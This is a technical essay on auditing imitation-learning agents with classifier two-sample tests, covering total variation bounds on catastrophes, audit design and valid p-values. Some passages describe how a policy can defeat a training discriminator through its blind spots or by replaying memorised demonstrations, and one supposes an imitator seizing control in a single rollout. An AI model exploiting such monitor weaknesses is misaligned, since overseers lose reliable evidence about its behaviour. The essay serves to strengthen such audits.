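# Auditing human imitators with classifier two-sample tests

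## What the audit tests and why it needs a new classifier

An imitator is an AI system that developers train to behave like human demonstrators, for example when driving a car or playing a video game. A classifier two-sample test is one way to check how well the training worked. An auditor gathers episodes of human and imitator behaviour, trains a classifier (a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new ones) to tell the two apart, and measures its accuracy on episodes it was not trained on. Accuracy reliably above one half means that the imitator and the humans behave differently. Accuracy near one half could mean that they behave alike, or only that this classifier, with this much data, did not detect the difference.

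A demonstration is one recorded episode of human behaviour, and a rollout is one complete episode that the imitator produces. People and imitators both vary from one episode to the next, so the audit compares the probability distribution of demonstrations, $P$, with that of rollouts, $Q$. A perfect imitator has $Q = P$. It produces each kind of episode, including clumsy ones, as often as humans do, but it need not reproduce any particular demonstration.

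### Why the distance between P and Q matters

The *total variation distance* between $P$ and $Q$, or TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. It runs from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they have nothing in common. An event here is anything that either happens in an episode or doesn't: a crash, a left turn, a left turn followed by a crash. The safety argument for wanting TV small takes two lines. For every event $A$,

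$$Q(A) - P(A) \le \mathrm{TV}(P,Q),$$

so if TV is at most $d$, then

$$Q(A) \le P(A) + d.$$

The probability of any event, catastrophic or otherwise, is at most $d$ higher under the imitator than under the human. The bound is appealing mainly because nobody has to list the catastrophes in advance.

Suppose that every driving episode ends in one of three ways, with these probabilities:

| Ending | Human ($P$) | Imitator ($Q$) |
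|---|---|---|
| Smooth stop | 0.900 | 0.880 |
| Hard braking | 0.099 | 0.099 |
| Crash | 0.001 | 0.021 |

The TV distance here is 0.02, and the imitator's crash rate exactly reaches the bound, since 0.001 + 0.02 = 0.021. The bound is very loose for rare events because it adds $d$ to the human's rate instead of multiplying that rate. This imitator crashes 21 times as often as the human, even though the distance is only 0.02. For a catastrophe that humans practically never cause, the upper bound on the imitator's rate is practically $d$ itself. A $d$ of 0.02 therefore allows about 200 catastrophes in 10,000 rollouts.

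Some safety researchers rely heavily on this sort of reasoning. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) rebut six arguments that an advanced imitator of humans would pose an extinction risk. Their own argument for safety is that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, so an imitator that did so would be a terrible imitation and easy to distinguish from a person. They also argue that an advanced imitator will probably imitate well, which is an empirical premise about a particular system that an audit can test.

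In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) proved a bound for an imitator that can query its demonstrator. If an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator acting the whole time, the proof puts an upper limit on its likelihood with the imitator acting instead. The proof covers their algorithm, so auditors still have to measure the behavior of imitators trained in other ways.

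### From distance to accuracy

TV is a maximum over all possible events, and nobody can go through all possible events by hand. Classification offers a way in. Take a balanced data set, half demonstrations and half rollouts, and a classifier that answers "imitator" for every episode in some set $A$ and "human" for the rest. It is right on a share $Q(A)$ of the rollouts and a share $1 - P(A)$ of the demonstrations, so its accuracy is

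$$\tfrac{1}{2}Q(A) + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(1 - P(A)\bigr) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(Q(A) - P(A)\bigr).$$

The best classifier uses the set $A$ that maximizes the difference on the right, and this maximum is TV by definition. The best possible accuracy is therefore $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{TV}$.

In the driving example, the best rule is to answer "imitator" after a crash, "human" after a smooth stop, and either after hard braking. This rule is right 51% of the time, barely better than a coin toss, even though the imitator crashes 21 times as often as the human.

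None of this mathematics is new. *Mimic and Classify* (2018) lists the identity as folklore, along with the rule that attains it, which is to give each episode the label of whichever distribution makes it more probable. *When Machine Learning Gets Personal* (2025) derives the corresponding lower bound on the error rate, $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \mathrm{TV})$, and credits it to the statistician Lucien Le Cam.

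The identity also quantifies "easy to distinguish". Suppose an imitator seizes control in one rollout out of 10,000 and matches its demonstrators perfectly in all the others. The difference would be unmistakable in that one rollout, but the best accuracy a classifier could achieve across all rollouts is 50.005%.

A trained classifier is rarely the best possible one, so its accuracy can only understate the total variation (TV) distance. *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance* (Tao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses this to audit synthetic data, with one minus twice any classifier's error rate as a lower bound on TV. The classifier's *advantage*, which is its accuracy on balanced data minus one half, is often easier to work with. TV is at least twice the advantage, so a true accuracy of 60% means that TV is at least 0.2. An accuracy of 50% gives no upper bound on TV.

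### Testing with a classifier

On a finite sample, luck alone will often push a classifier's accuracy above 50% even when $P$ and $Q$ are identical, so the auditor uses a hypothesis test to decide whether the result is evidence of a difference. The *null hypothesis* is that $P$ equals $Q$. The *p-value* is the probability that an audit of a perfect imitator would give a result at least as large as the one observed. For accuracy on held-out episodes, this is the probability that fair coin tosses, one per episode, would give at least as many heads as the classifier gave correct answers. If the p-value falls below a level the auditor fixed beforehand, commonly 0.05, the auditor rejects the null hypothesis and reports a difference. A p-value of 0.03 means that 3% of audits of perfect imitators would give a result at least this large, not that the imitator has a 3% chance of being perfect.

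The quality of such a test depends on its false positive rate and its power. The *false positive rate* is the probability that the test reports a difference when $P$ equals $Q$, and a valid p-value keeps it at or below the chosen level. *Power* is the probability that the test reports a difference when some stated difference exists. An audit with a power of 0.8 against the crash-prone driver above would miss that driver one time in five. Power depends on which difference is stated, so an audit can have high power against a driver who brakes late in every episode and almost none against one who runs a red light once a year.

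Textbook two-sample tests work well when each observation is a single number, but a rollout is thousands of numbers. Jerome Friedman (2003), in *On Multivariate Goodness–of–Fit and Two–Sample Testing*, proposed pooling the two samples, labelling each observation by its origin, and training a classifier to predict the label. The classifier then gives each observation a single-number score, and an ordinary one-dimensional test can compare the scores of the two samples. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, credited Friedman with the idea, replaced the scores with held-out accuracy, and coined the name *classifier two-sample test*, or C2ST. Stolte, Kappenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity*, sorted 118 ways of comparing data sets into ten classes, one of which is classification.

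Friedman warned that null hypotheses are seldom strictly true and that, with enough data, a flexible classifier will detect any difference, however small. No real imitator has $Q$ exactly equal to $P$, so a rejection on its own is weak grounds for alarm. The auditor should look at the size of the advantage and at the episodes that produced it. Friedman also noted that the test's power can depend heavily on the choice of classifier, because a method that is sensitive to small shifts in many variables can miss a large shift in a few.

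### Why the discriminator from training is weak evidence

Some imitators are trained together with a classifier. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduced a method of the same name that trains two neural networks in alternation. The policy chooses the imitator's actions. The discriminator receives a situation and the action taken in it, and estimates whether the pair came from the policy or from the demonstrator. In each round, the current policy generates a batch of new episodes, and the algorithm updates the discriminator to separate these from the demonstrations. The algorithm then holds the discriminator fixed and uses reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a reward) to move the policy towards behaviour that the discriminator classes as the demonstrator's. The discriminator's task gets harder as the policy improves (*An Introduction to Deep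 Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, 2025). Ho and Ermon count the policy as successful when the discriminator can no longer separate its behaviour from the demonstrator's, a criterion they borrow from the image generators that inspired the method.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a related scheme on safety grounds in *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, published on Arbital, a website of explanatory essays. Hugh, a human, and Arthur, an AI system, each attempt the same task, and Eva, another AI system, guesses which output came from which of them. A correct guess earns Eva a point and costs Arthur one, and a wrong guess does the reverse. Hugh would almost never do anything catastrophic, so if Eva can recognise catastrophic consequences, she can treat them as a sign of Arthur, and training will push Arthur away from them. The safety argument depends on Eva having that ability.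 Hugh must complete the task, but he does so in whatever way looks most like Arthur, to give Arthur something feasible to copy. This moves $P$ towards $Q$, whereas in an audit the demonstrators behave as they normally would and $P$ stays fixed.

Eva's final accuracy can't serve as the audit. Eva is a *training discriminator*, meaning a classifier whose output the imitator was optimised against, and such a classifier can perform at chance for reasons unrelated to how well the imitator matches humans.

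The most basic problem is that training optimised the policy for this result, adjusting it over thousands of updates until this one network could no longer distinguish its episodes from the demonstrations. The policy could get there by matching the humans or by exploiting the network's blind spots. Tang (2020), in *Lessons Learned from the Training of GANs on Artificial Datasets*, a study of generative adversarial networks (GANs, the image generators mentioned above), observes that a generator only has to defeat the discriminator of the current iteration. Tang also cites a proof that a generator can do this by reproducing a limited number of images from its training set. An equivalent imitator would replay a few memorised demonstrations and leave out most of what people do.

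Christiano's follow-up on Arbital, *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, points out that the two networks can also cycle indefinitely, with Eva losing at every step, if Eva trains only against Arthur's current strategy. Suppose Arthur turns left too often. Eva learns to treat left turns as a sign of Arthur, so Arthur's training shifts him to turning right too often, and Eva's rule then does worse than chance. Eva relearns, and Arthur shifts back. If Eva's accuracy is measured just after Arthur shifts, it will be at or below 50%, even though Arthur has never driven like Hugh. Christiano's remedy is to train Eva against every strategy Arthur has used so far.

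Accuracy near 50% may also mean that learning has stopped, and accuracy alone doesn't distinguish this from successful imitation. A discriminator that is too small, or has a badly chosen learning rate, will hover around 50% whatever the imitator does. The policy can also get stuck, and if training ends soon afterwards, the discriminator may not have had enough updates to exploit the remaining differences.

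The last problem would remain even with a perfect discriminator, because Ho and Ermon's network classifies one situation and one action at a time. They cite a theorem that matching the frequencies of these pairs determines the policy, but it applies only to policies that act on the current situation alone, and people remember what they did a minute ago. For example, a driver might pass the same junction ten times in an episode and strictly alternate between left and right, starting with either equally often. If the recorded situation leaves out the previous turn, an imitator that tosses a coin each time produces the same pairs at the same rates, so no classifier of single pairs can do better than chance. But the imitator alternates perfectly in only one of every 512 episodes on average, so a classifier that sees whole episodes can reach about 99.9% accuracy. Cohen and colleagues give a related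 reason to consider whole episodes, which is that one mistake during learning can lead to completely different events afterwards.

### What a fresh classifier adds

A *fresh classifier* is trained from scratch by the auditor after the developers have frozen the imitator, and plays no part in training or selecting it. The imitator therefore cannot have adapted to this classifier. Because the imitator no longer changes, the two networks cannot keep adapting to each other in a cycle, and the auditor can train the classifier until its accuracy stops improving. The fresh classifier can also take whole episodes as input, even if the training discriminator took single actions.

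The audit's classifier must not have been used to select the imitator, and this condition is easy to break. If developers save ten versions of an imitator and release the one a classifier is worst at distinguishing from the demonstrators, they have optimised against that classifier, if only weakly, and the audit needs a different one.

Tang applied this method to image generators, training GANs on artificial data with an unlimited supply of samples. Tang designed the generators so that some setting of their parameters would reproduce the data exactly. During training, the discriminator received five updates for every update of the generator. Tang then trained an independent classifier, the "Judge", for another 100,000 iterations against the finished generator. By several measures of distance, the generators had failed to find the parameters that would have made them perfect, even though they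 had enough data and capacity to do so.

Lopez-Paz and Oquab argue for training a new discriminator because the one trained alongside a GAN may have overfitted to particular artefacts of the generator, which would make it a poor test. They ran two-sample tests comparing generated images with real photographs withheld from training. Tests on raw pixels separated real from fake almost perfectly, whether the generator's images looked good or bad, because the generated images contained faint checkerboard patterns. Images that look convincing to people can therefore be trivially easy to detect. But most users of an image generator would not mind a faint checkerboard pattern, and an imitator of human drivers might likewise be detectable through a harmless tremor in the steering signal. The auditor then has to decide whether to remove the tremor and test again for differences that matter more.

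If the training discriminator beats chance on new episodes by more than luck would explain, we can still conclude that $P$ and $Q$ differ, because the lower bound on TV holds for any classifier, however it was trained. But its failure to beat chance is only weak evidence that $P$ and $Q$ are the same.

The audit runs as follows:

1. Freeze the imitator, and choose the significance level and the sample sizes.
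2. Collect rollouts, and demonstrations that the developers withheld from training, under matching conditions.
3. Label each episode by its origin and set part of the data aside as a held-out set.
4. Train a fresh classifier on the remainder.
5. Run it on the held-out episodes and compute a p-value from the result.
6. Search separately for non-human behaviour that appears in only a small fraction of rollouts.
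7. Plant known deviations in a sample and measure how often the same procedure detects them.

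## Collecting comparable rollouts and demonstrations

A classifier will use any difference between the two samples, whether it comes from the imitator's behaviour or from the roads, the people or the recording software. The auditor can't tell which from the accuracy alone. Making the result interpretable therefore depends mostly on what the auditor decides to record, and how, before any training.

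### Single actions, windows or whole episodes

One observation in the audit can be a single action together with its situation, a window of consecutive steps, or a whole episode. This choice limits which differences the test can find. Some differences are visible in whole episodes but not in single actions, as with the driver who alternates between left and right at a junction. A window can reveal some of these differences but may miss patterns that span more steps than it covers.

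Suppose that every driving episode includes ten identical toll plazas with two lanes. Human drivers pick left or right at random each time. The imitator picks at random at the first plaza and then keeps to that side for the rest of the episode. In a window of $k$ consecutive choices, the imitator's choices always agree, while a human's agree with probability $2^{1-k}$. The best rule is to answer "imitator" whenever they agree, and its accuracy is $1 - 2^{-k}$:

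| Choices in the window | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 75% |
| 3 | 87.5% |
| 5 | 96.9% |
| 10 (whole episode) | 99.9% |

Such blind spots are general. Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022) proved in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* that for any policy, under mild conditions, some memoryless policy takes each action in each situation just as often on average. In their example, an agent repeats one action a fixed number of times, say nine, and then stops. A memoryless agent that stops with probability 1/10 at every step also averages nine repetitions and one stop per episode, but only 3.9% of its episodes last exactly ten steps, as all of the first agent's do.

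Matching the average counts per episode guarantees equal averages for any quantity that adds up over steps, such as fuel used. It also equalises the crash rate, provided a crash ends the episode and is recorded. It does not guarantee that patterns spanning several steps will match.

Researchers still use measures based on single actions. In *Stack more levels*, Arimura, Li and Togelius (2026) trained agents to play Super Mario Bros. and measured how often an agent's most likely action matched the recorded human action. Fine-tuning on human play raised average agreement from 1.5% to 32.4%. The authors say they make no claim about strategy or intent. Agreement is also an awkward target for an imitator because people vary. If people jump half the time in some situation, even a perfect imitator can't exceed 50% agreement there.

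The natural unit for a safety audit is the whole episode, because the bound on catastrophes concerns events in an episode. Lengthening the window also never lowers the best possible accuracy, since a classifier can ignore the extra steps. But a thousand episodes of a thousand steps each provide only a thousand observations, even though they contain a million actions. One compromise is to train the classifier on windows and average its scores over each episode. This keeps the episode as the unit for the test, but the classifier will still miss patterns longer than its window.

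### Matching the situations

Write $x$ for the context of an episode (the starting state, the task, the weather or the prompt) and $y$ for the behaviour that follows. The probability of an episode factors into two parts:

$$P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x), \qquad Q(x,y) = Q(x)\,Q(y \mid x).$$

A *joint test* checks whether $P(x,y) = Q(x,y)$, so it detects a difference in either the contexts or the behaviour. A *conditional test* checks only whether $P(y \mid x) = Q(y \mid x)$, that is, whether the human and the imitator behave alike in the same context. When both face the same distribution of contexts, the two tests are equivalent, and an ordinary C2ST is sufficient.

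When the demonstrations and rollouts come from different contexts, the joint test can reject a perfect imitator. Suppose 20% of the demonstrations but 50% of the rollouts are at night, and the imitator drives exactly like the humans in both conditions. A classifier that answers "imitator" at night and "human" by day is right 65% of the time. Developers of self-driving cars face a similar problem when they compare software versions. Different versions meet different traffic on the road, so an apparent improvement may only reflect easier scenarios (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation*).

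The best remedy is to start each rollout from the recorded starting state of a demonstration. In *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) trained a simulated robot arm to lift a block, using 100 human demonstrations and a discriminator. With two irrelevant blocks on the table, the discriminator reached perfect accuracy by memorising the blocks' starting positions in all 100 demonstrations, and the robot learned badly. The robot did much better when its own episodes began from those starting positions. In an audit, held-out episodes give some protection against this kind of memorising, but not if the human sample reuses a small set of starting positions that the rollouts do not share.

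Chatterjee, Niu and Bhattacharya (2024) formalize the matched design in *A Kernel-Based Conditional Two-Sample Test Using Nearest Neighbors*. They draw one response from each source in every context and compare the responses, without needing to know how common each context is. One of their applications is checking an emulator, a fast model trained to stand in for a slow scientific simulator. An auditor can run an emulator, like most imitators, as often as needed in the same context. The paper's resampling test uses these repeated runs to control the false positive rate at any sample size.

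A demonstration and the rollout matched to its starting state should stay on the same side of the later split into training and held-out data. Otherwise the classifier may learn to associate that starting state with the label "human" and then mislabel the held-out rollout that begins there.

### When the contexts cannot be matched

When demonstrations come from real roads and the imitator can't be put in the same traffic, the auditor needs a true conditional test, which is much harder. Lee, Cha and Kim (2026) proved in *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* that when contexts are continuous, a test that controls its false positive rate for all distributions can't have power above that rate against any alternative. With a false positive rate of 5%, it would detect any real difference at most 5% of the time. Roughly, this is because no two episodes have exactly the same context,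 so any difference in behaviour could come from a very fine dependence on context that the human and imitator share. To do better, the auditor needs an assumption, for example that behaviour changes smoothly with the context.

One of their methods reweights the rollouts by the *density ratio* of the contexts,

$$r(x) = \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

The auditor uses these weights both in training the classifier and in computing its accuracy:

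$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Pr_P(\text{answer ``human''}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_Q\bigl[r(x)\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{answer ``imitator''}\}\bigr].$$

If the human and the imitator behave alike in every context, the average of accuracy on the demonstrations and weighted accuracy on the rollouts is one half for every classifier. In the example above, the ratio is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 by day and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 at night. The rule that relied on darkness is right on 80% of the demonstrations, but its weighted accuracy on the rollouts is only 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%. The average is 50%, so the rule no longer detects a spurious difference.

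An auditor who set the mix of contexts on both sides knows the ratio. Otherwise, the auditor has to estimate it accurately from separate data. Lee and colleagues use 50% of their data to train the classifier, 40% to estimate the ratio, and 10% for the test. They rotate the data between the last two uses to recover some efficiency. They also warn that very large or irregular ratios make the result unstable. If the demonstrations include snow and the rollouts do not, no weighting can correct for this, and the comparison has to leave snow out.

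The context must contain only things settled before the driver acts. Lu and colleagues reweight scenarios using a summary that includes the test vehicle's own movements, which is reasonable when the driving policy stays fixed. In an audit, however, the two samples come from different drivers, so weighting by the distance to the car in front would erase a real difference in how closely they follow.

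### How many independent observations there are

Suppose that 50 people each record 200 driving episodes. That makes 10,000 demonstrations, but a cautious driver is cautious in most of their episodes, so the 200th episode adds much less information than the first episode of a new person. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the *design effect*. For groups of equal size $m$, it is

$$1 + (m - 1)\rho,$$

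where $\rho$ is the correlation between two observations from the same group. Dividing the total by the design effect gives the number of independent observations that would estimate an average equally well. With $m = 200$:

| Correlation between one person's episodes | Design effect | Effective number of demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 2.99 | 3,344 |
| 0.05 | 10.95 | 913 |
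| 0.2 | 40.8 | 245 |
| 1 | 200 | 50 |

The correlation here is measured on whatever the auditor averages, such as whether an episode contains hard braking or whether the classifier labels it correctly. Even a correlation of 0.05, which would be easy to overlook, makes the effective number of episodes over 90% smaller than the actual number. Collecting more episodes from the same people barely helps. At that correlation, doubling to 400 episodes per person raises the effective number from 913 to 955, while doubling the number of people raises it to 1,826.

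Dependence also affects how the auditor splits the data. Suppose the imitator perfectly reproduces the whole population of drivers, so that each rollout resembles a new person. If episodes by the same 50 people appear in both the training and the held-out data, the classifier can learn to recognise those people and label all other episodes "imitator", which beats chance even though $P$ equals $Q$. Putting all of a person's episodes on one side of the split prevents this. Permutation tests, which compute a p-value by shuffling labels, must also keep each person's episodes together.

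This assumes that $P$ describes drivers in general. If the imitator is only meant to reproduce these 50 people, the classifier can legitimately recognise them, and a split by episode that keeps each person's share constant is fine. The result then doesn't show how well the imitator reproduces other drivers.

Steps within an episode are even more strongly related, because each video frame is nearly a copy of the one before, so no split should divide an episode. Żołna and colleagues kept 25 human demonstrations out of training, and a discriminator that had memorised its training set scored them as the robot's. If they had instead held out random frames from the original demonstrations, the block positions it had memorised would have appeared in those frames too, and the discriminator would have seemed to work.

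Scoring the same episodes again doesn't create new observations either. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues, 2026) reports that classifiers trained to recognise AI agents browsing the web missed no agents in 22,990 predictions. These predictions cover only 2,299 sessions, which were scored ten times, after retraining with a different random seed each time. Rollouts can also be dependent, for instance if the imitator carries memory from one episode into the next, so the auditor should reset the imitator before each rollout.

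### Differences that come from the recording

Some differences between rollouts and demonstrations come from how they were recorded. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021) used human demonstrations of a simulated robot hand opening a door and hammering a nail. The demonstrators could end an episode once they considered the task complete, and some of their episodes ran longer than 200 steps. The agents could not end an episode and always ran for exactly 200 steps. A classifier of whole episodes could therefore ignore how the hand moved and almost always be right by answering "imitator" at exactly 200 steps and "human" otherwise.

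Orsini and colleagues' discriminators received single steps, so they couldn't measure episode length directly. But an agent that has to fill 200 steps may need to move at a different speed from the human, or stand idle after the door is open, and single steps can reveal that. Orsini and colleagues suspect that this is why their agents learned better from human data when the discriminator did not receive the actions, though they did not test the explanation. Padding finished episodes with a special end state is a common fix in training, but it wouldn't help in an audit because the classifier can detect where the padding starts. It is better to give the imitator the same option to stop as the human, or to end every episode by the same automatic rule. Arimura and colleagues similarly gave their fine-tuned Mario agents five lives because the human players had five.

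The interface can also reveal whether a session came from a person or an agent. The web agents that Choudhary and colleagues studied controlled the browser through Playwright, a program for automating browsers. Their clicks lasted under 2 milliseconds, against about 110 for people, and their scrolling produced none of the signals of a physical mouse wheel. The classifier recognised all 524 sessions even when the agent moved the cursor along adapted recordings of real human movements. It did not need the features meant to capture the agent's rhythm of pausing to think and then acting. Choudhary and colleagues conclude that the classifier detects the automation software and provides no evidence about the agent's reasoning. An imitator that made exactly the same decisions as a person would therefore fail the audit if it acted through this interface.

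Other design choices leave similar traces. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) found that agents' mouse and keyboard patterns depend on whether they work from screenshots or from the page's underlying code. *Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?* (2026) instructed its models to click in the centre of each element, which few people would take care to do. Formatting can also leave traces, for example if one logging program stores steering angles to two decimal places and the other to six.

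Deleting such features can only reduce what the classifier can find, and it removes harmful differences along with harmless ones. Without episode lengths, the audit may miss an imitator that keeps hammering after the nail is in. Orsini and colleagues note that human demonstrators sometimes pause to think. Cutting these pauses would make the samples look more alike, but it would also hide an imitator's failure to hesitate before a dangerous manoeuvre.

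Deleting features may not even remove the artefact. The human sessions in the browsing study came from people solving CAPTCHAs with a mouse, while the agents filled in forms, logged in and read articles. Choudhary and colleagues consider the matter settled because they still detected every agent after removing the features most obviously tied to the task, such as typing speed. But the remaining features include the rate of mouse movements, which surely also depends on whether someone is solving a visual puzzle or reading Wikipedia. The task can't easily explain the millisecond clicks, but only human recordings of the same tasks would show how much of the remaining difference is due to the agents.

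Where possible, the auditor should prevent the artefact by passing human and imitator actions through the same interface and logging software. The auditor can check for recording differences by replaying recorded human actions through the imitator's interface. If a classifier can tell the originals from the replays, the difference comes from the recording. Another check adapts a technique of Żołna and colleagues, who used the first ten frames of each episode, before much behaviour has taken place, to find features irrelevant to the task. If a classifier beats chance on those frames alone, the starting situations or the recordings probably differ.

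If an artefact remains, the auditor can run the test with and without the affected feature and report both results. The auditor should fix the list of features to drop before anyone sees the accuracy, because repeatedly deleting whatever the classifier relies on will eventually produce a null result for any imitator.

### Demonstrations the imitator has not seen

The audit must use demonstrations that the imitator was not trained on. If an imitator simply replays its training demonstrations, and the auditor uses those same demonstrations as the human sample, the two samples consist of the same episodes. A flexible classifier could score below 50%, because it learns to label an episode as human and then gives the same label to the imitator's copy in the held-out set. A test for above-chance accuracy would then detect no difference, even though the imitator has learned nothing beyond its training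 set.

*A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models* (Meehan, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta, 2020) observes that a model which reproduces its training set passes most of the usual tests for generative models. One exception is a classifier that gives each example the label of its nearest neighbour. When every training example has an exact copy in the other sample, that copy is its nearest neighbour and has the wrong label, so accuracy drops to zero. Accuracy far below chance is therefore also a warning sign.

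Using new demonstrations removes the false match but may not expose the copying. Suppose the auditor trains the classifier on 250 rollouts and tests it on another 250. If the imitator replays 100 memorised episodes at random, about 92% of the held-out rollouts also occur in the classifier's training data, so a classifier that recognises repeats is about 96% accurate. If the imitator replays 10,000 episodes, only about 2.5% recur, and accuracy falls to about 51%.

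Meehan and colleagues' test checks directly for copying by comparing the model's output and fresh human data with the training data. Applied to an imitator, it would measure the distance from each rollout and each held-out demonstration to the closest training demonstration. If the rollouts are systematically closer, the imitator is copying. The test makes this comparison separately in different regions of the data, because copying in one region and poor imitation in another can cancel out. The auditor needs the imitator's training data and a sensible measure of distance between episodes.

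Imitators may copy their demonstrations. *Demystifying Diffusion Policies* (2025) argues that diffusion policies, a popular type of robot controller, essentially memorise a lookup table of action sequences when they train on few demonstrations. One such controller produced an action sequence from its training data even when shown pictures of cats and dogs. An episode with copied actions may look new as a whole because the surroundings have changed, so the auditor should also compare shorter action sequences.

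In the matched design, rollouts should begin from the starting states of held-out demonstrations, since an imitator that has memorised its training set could replay the right episode from a familiar start. The held-out demonstrations also must not be used to choose between versions of the imitator. Arimura and colleagues kept 95 human trajectories out of training, but they set the strength of the imitation reward by maximising action agreement, the measure they later report. They do not say whether that search used the same 95 trajectories. If it did, those trajectories no longer provide an independent check.

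## Training the classifier and computing a valid p-value

Once the two samples are comparable, the test itself is short. In the version by Lopez-Paz and Oquab, the auditor does the following:

1. Label every demonstration 0 and every rollout 1.
2. Pool the episodes and shuffle them.
3. Split them into a training part and a held-out part, keeping related episodes on the same side.
4. Train a fresh classifier on the training part.
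5. Have the classifier score each held-out episode. The score is its estimate of the probability that the episode is a rollout, and a score above the cutoff of 1/2 counts as the answer "imitator".
6. Count the correct answers and compute the p-value.

Lopez-Paz and Oquab note that model selection on the training part is unrestricted, so in step 4 the auditor can, for example, try ten architectures there and keep the best. Reporting the best of several results on the held-out part would invalidate the p-value.

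A bad classifier lowers the test's power but doesn't cause false positives. In *The Classification Permutation Test*, Gagnon-Bartsch and Shem-Tov (2016) simulated two groups of 100 observations with three variables each. Every variable had the same distribution in both groups, and only the correlations between variables differed. Logistic regression on the three variables could not separate the groups, but it succeeded when products of pairs of variables were added. A random forest, which averages the votes of many decision trees, also succeeded. An auditor should therefore pick a classifier that can represent combinations of features, including, for whole episodes, combinations of actions far apart in time.

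### The null distribution of accuracy

Suppose that $P = Q$ and that the classifier is finished. The auditor tosses a coin to decide whether the next held-out episode will be a demonstration or a rollout. Both come from the same distribution, so the episode contains no information about the coin, and the classifier's answer is right with probability 1/2 whatever it is. Over $n$ independent episodes, the number of correct answers $K$ therefore follows

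$$K \sim \mathrm{Binomial}(n, \tfrac{1}{2}),$$

and for large $n$ the accuracy $K/n$ is approximately

$$\mathrm{Normal}\bigl(\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{1}{4n}\bigr).$$

The second number is the variance, so the standard deviation is $1/(2\sqrt{n})$.

Suppose the classifier gets 5,150 of 10,000 held-out episodes right. If it were guessing, its accuracy would have a standard deviation of 0.005, so 0.515 is three standard deviations above chance. The exact binomial probability of getting at least 5,150 right by guessing is about 0.0014, so the auditor rejects the null hypothesis at the 5% level. The estimated advantage is only 0.015, which would put TV at 0.03 or more. To allow for luck, the auditor can subtract 1.645 standard deviations from the accuracy, and is then 95% confident that TV is at least about 0.014. The same accuracy on 1,000 episodes would give a p-value of 0.18.

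The calculation assumes that the held-out episodes are independent. Suppose the 5,000 demonstrations in this example come from 50 people, and that the correlation between one person's episodes is 0.05. If the classifier gives each answer about half the time, the standard deviation rises from 0.005 to about 0.0093. The result is then 1.6 standard deviations above chance, and the p-value rises from 0.0014 to about 0.054.

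### When the binomial reference is wrong

**Fixed class sizes.** Most auditors hold out a fixed number of episodes of each kind, say 5,000, rather than tossing a coin for each episode. If $P = Q$ and the classifier answers "imitator" for a share $q$ of episodes, the variance of its accuracy is then $q(1-q)/n$. This is close to its maximum of $1/(4n)$ when the classifier gives both answers about equally often, but far smaller when it nearly always gives the same one. For example, a classifier that always answers "human" scores exactly 50% every time.

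Suppose the classifier labels only 100 of the 10,000 episodes "imitator", and 80 of these are rollouts. Its labels are correct for 5,060 episodes. The binomial p-value is 0.12, so the auditor would not report a difference. But if $P = Q$, the probability that 80 or more of those 100 episodes are rollouts is less than one in a billion. The binomial reference keeps the false positive rate below 5% here, but it misses an obvious difference.

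Hediger, Michel and Näf (2019), in *On the Use of Random Forest for Two-Sample Testing*, fix this by estimating the variance from the two error rates separately. If the classifier is wrong on a share $L_0$ of the $n_0$ demonstrations and a share $L_1$ of the $n_1$ rollouts, the standard deviation of the average error is approximately

$$\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{L_0(1-L_0)}{n_0} + \frac{L_1(1-L_1)}{n_1}}.$$

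In the example this is about 0.001 instead of 0.005, and the result is six standard deviations above chance. The Normal approximation becomes unreliable when the classifier flags only a few episodes, so a permutation test (below) is safer in that case.

**Unequal classes.** Rollouts are usually easier to collect than demonstrations, so an auditor might hold out 9,000 rollouts and 1,000 demonstrations. A classifier that always answers "imitator" is then 90% accurate. Averaging the two classes' error rates, as in the formula above, fixes this because the two rates sum to one for every classifier when $P = Q$. If the classifier gives each answer half the time, these 10,000 episodes estimate the average only about as precisely as 3,600 episodes split evenly between the classes.

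Imbalance in the training data causes a less obvious problem. A classifier trained on nine rollouts for every demonstration gives a score below 1/2 only when the episode is over nine times as likely under $P$ as under $Q$. None of the three endings in the earlier driving example comes close, so even a perfectly trained classifier would answer "imitator" for smooth stops, hard braking and crashes alike. Its two error rates would be 1 and 0 at any sample size, and the auditor would never discover the crashes. Hediger and colleagues prove that the cutoff of 1/2 can fail in this way whenever the classes are unequal. They recommend setting the cutoff to the share of rollouts in the training data, here 0.9, which brings back the rule that attains the TV distance. (Auditors also move the cutoff for a different purpose, to look for rare behaviour.)

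In cross-validation, the auditor divides the data into folds and predicts the labels in each fold with a classifier trained on the others, so every episode is used for both training and testing. The predictions are no longer independent, because each episode's label influences the classifiers that predict the episodes in other folds.

A binomial test on leave-one-out accuracy can reject too often. Suppose 100 episodes are labeled by coin toss, and the classifier ignores the episode and predicts whichever label is more common in its training data. The auditor tests it on each episode after training it on the other 99. If 59 of the labels are "human", the classifier always predicts "human" and scores 59%, and it gets the same score if 59 are "imitator". At the 5% level, the binomial test rejects when at least 59 predictions are correct, which should happen in 4.4% of audits. Here it happens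 in 8.9%, because a split of 59 to 41 or wider leads to rejection whichever label is more common.

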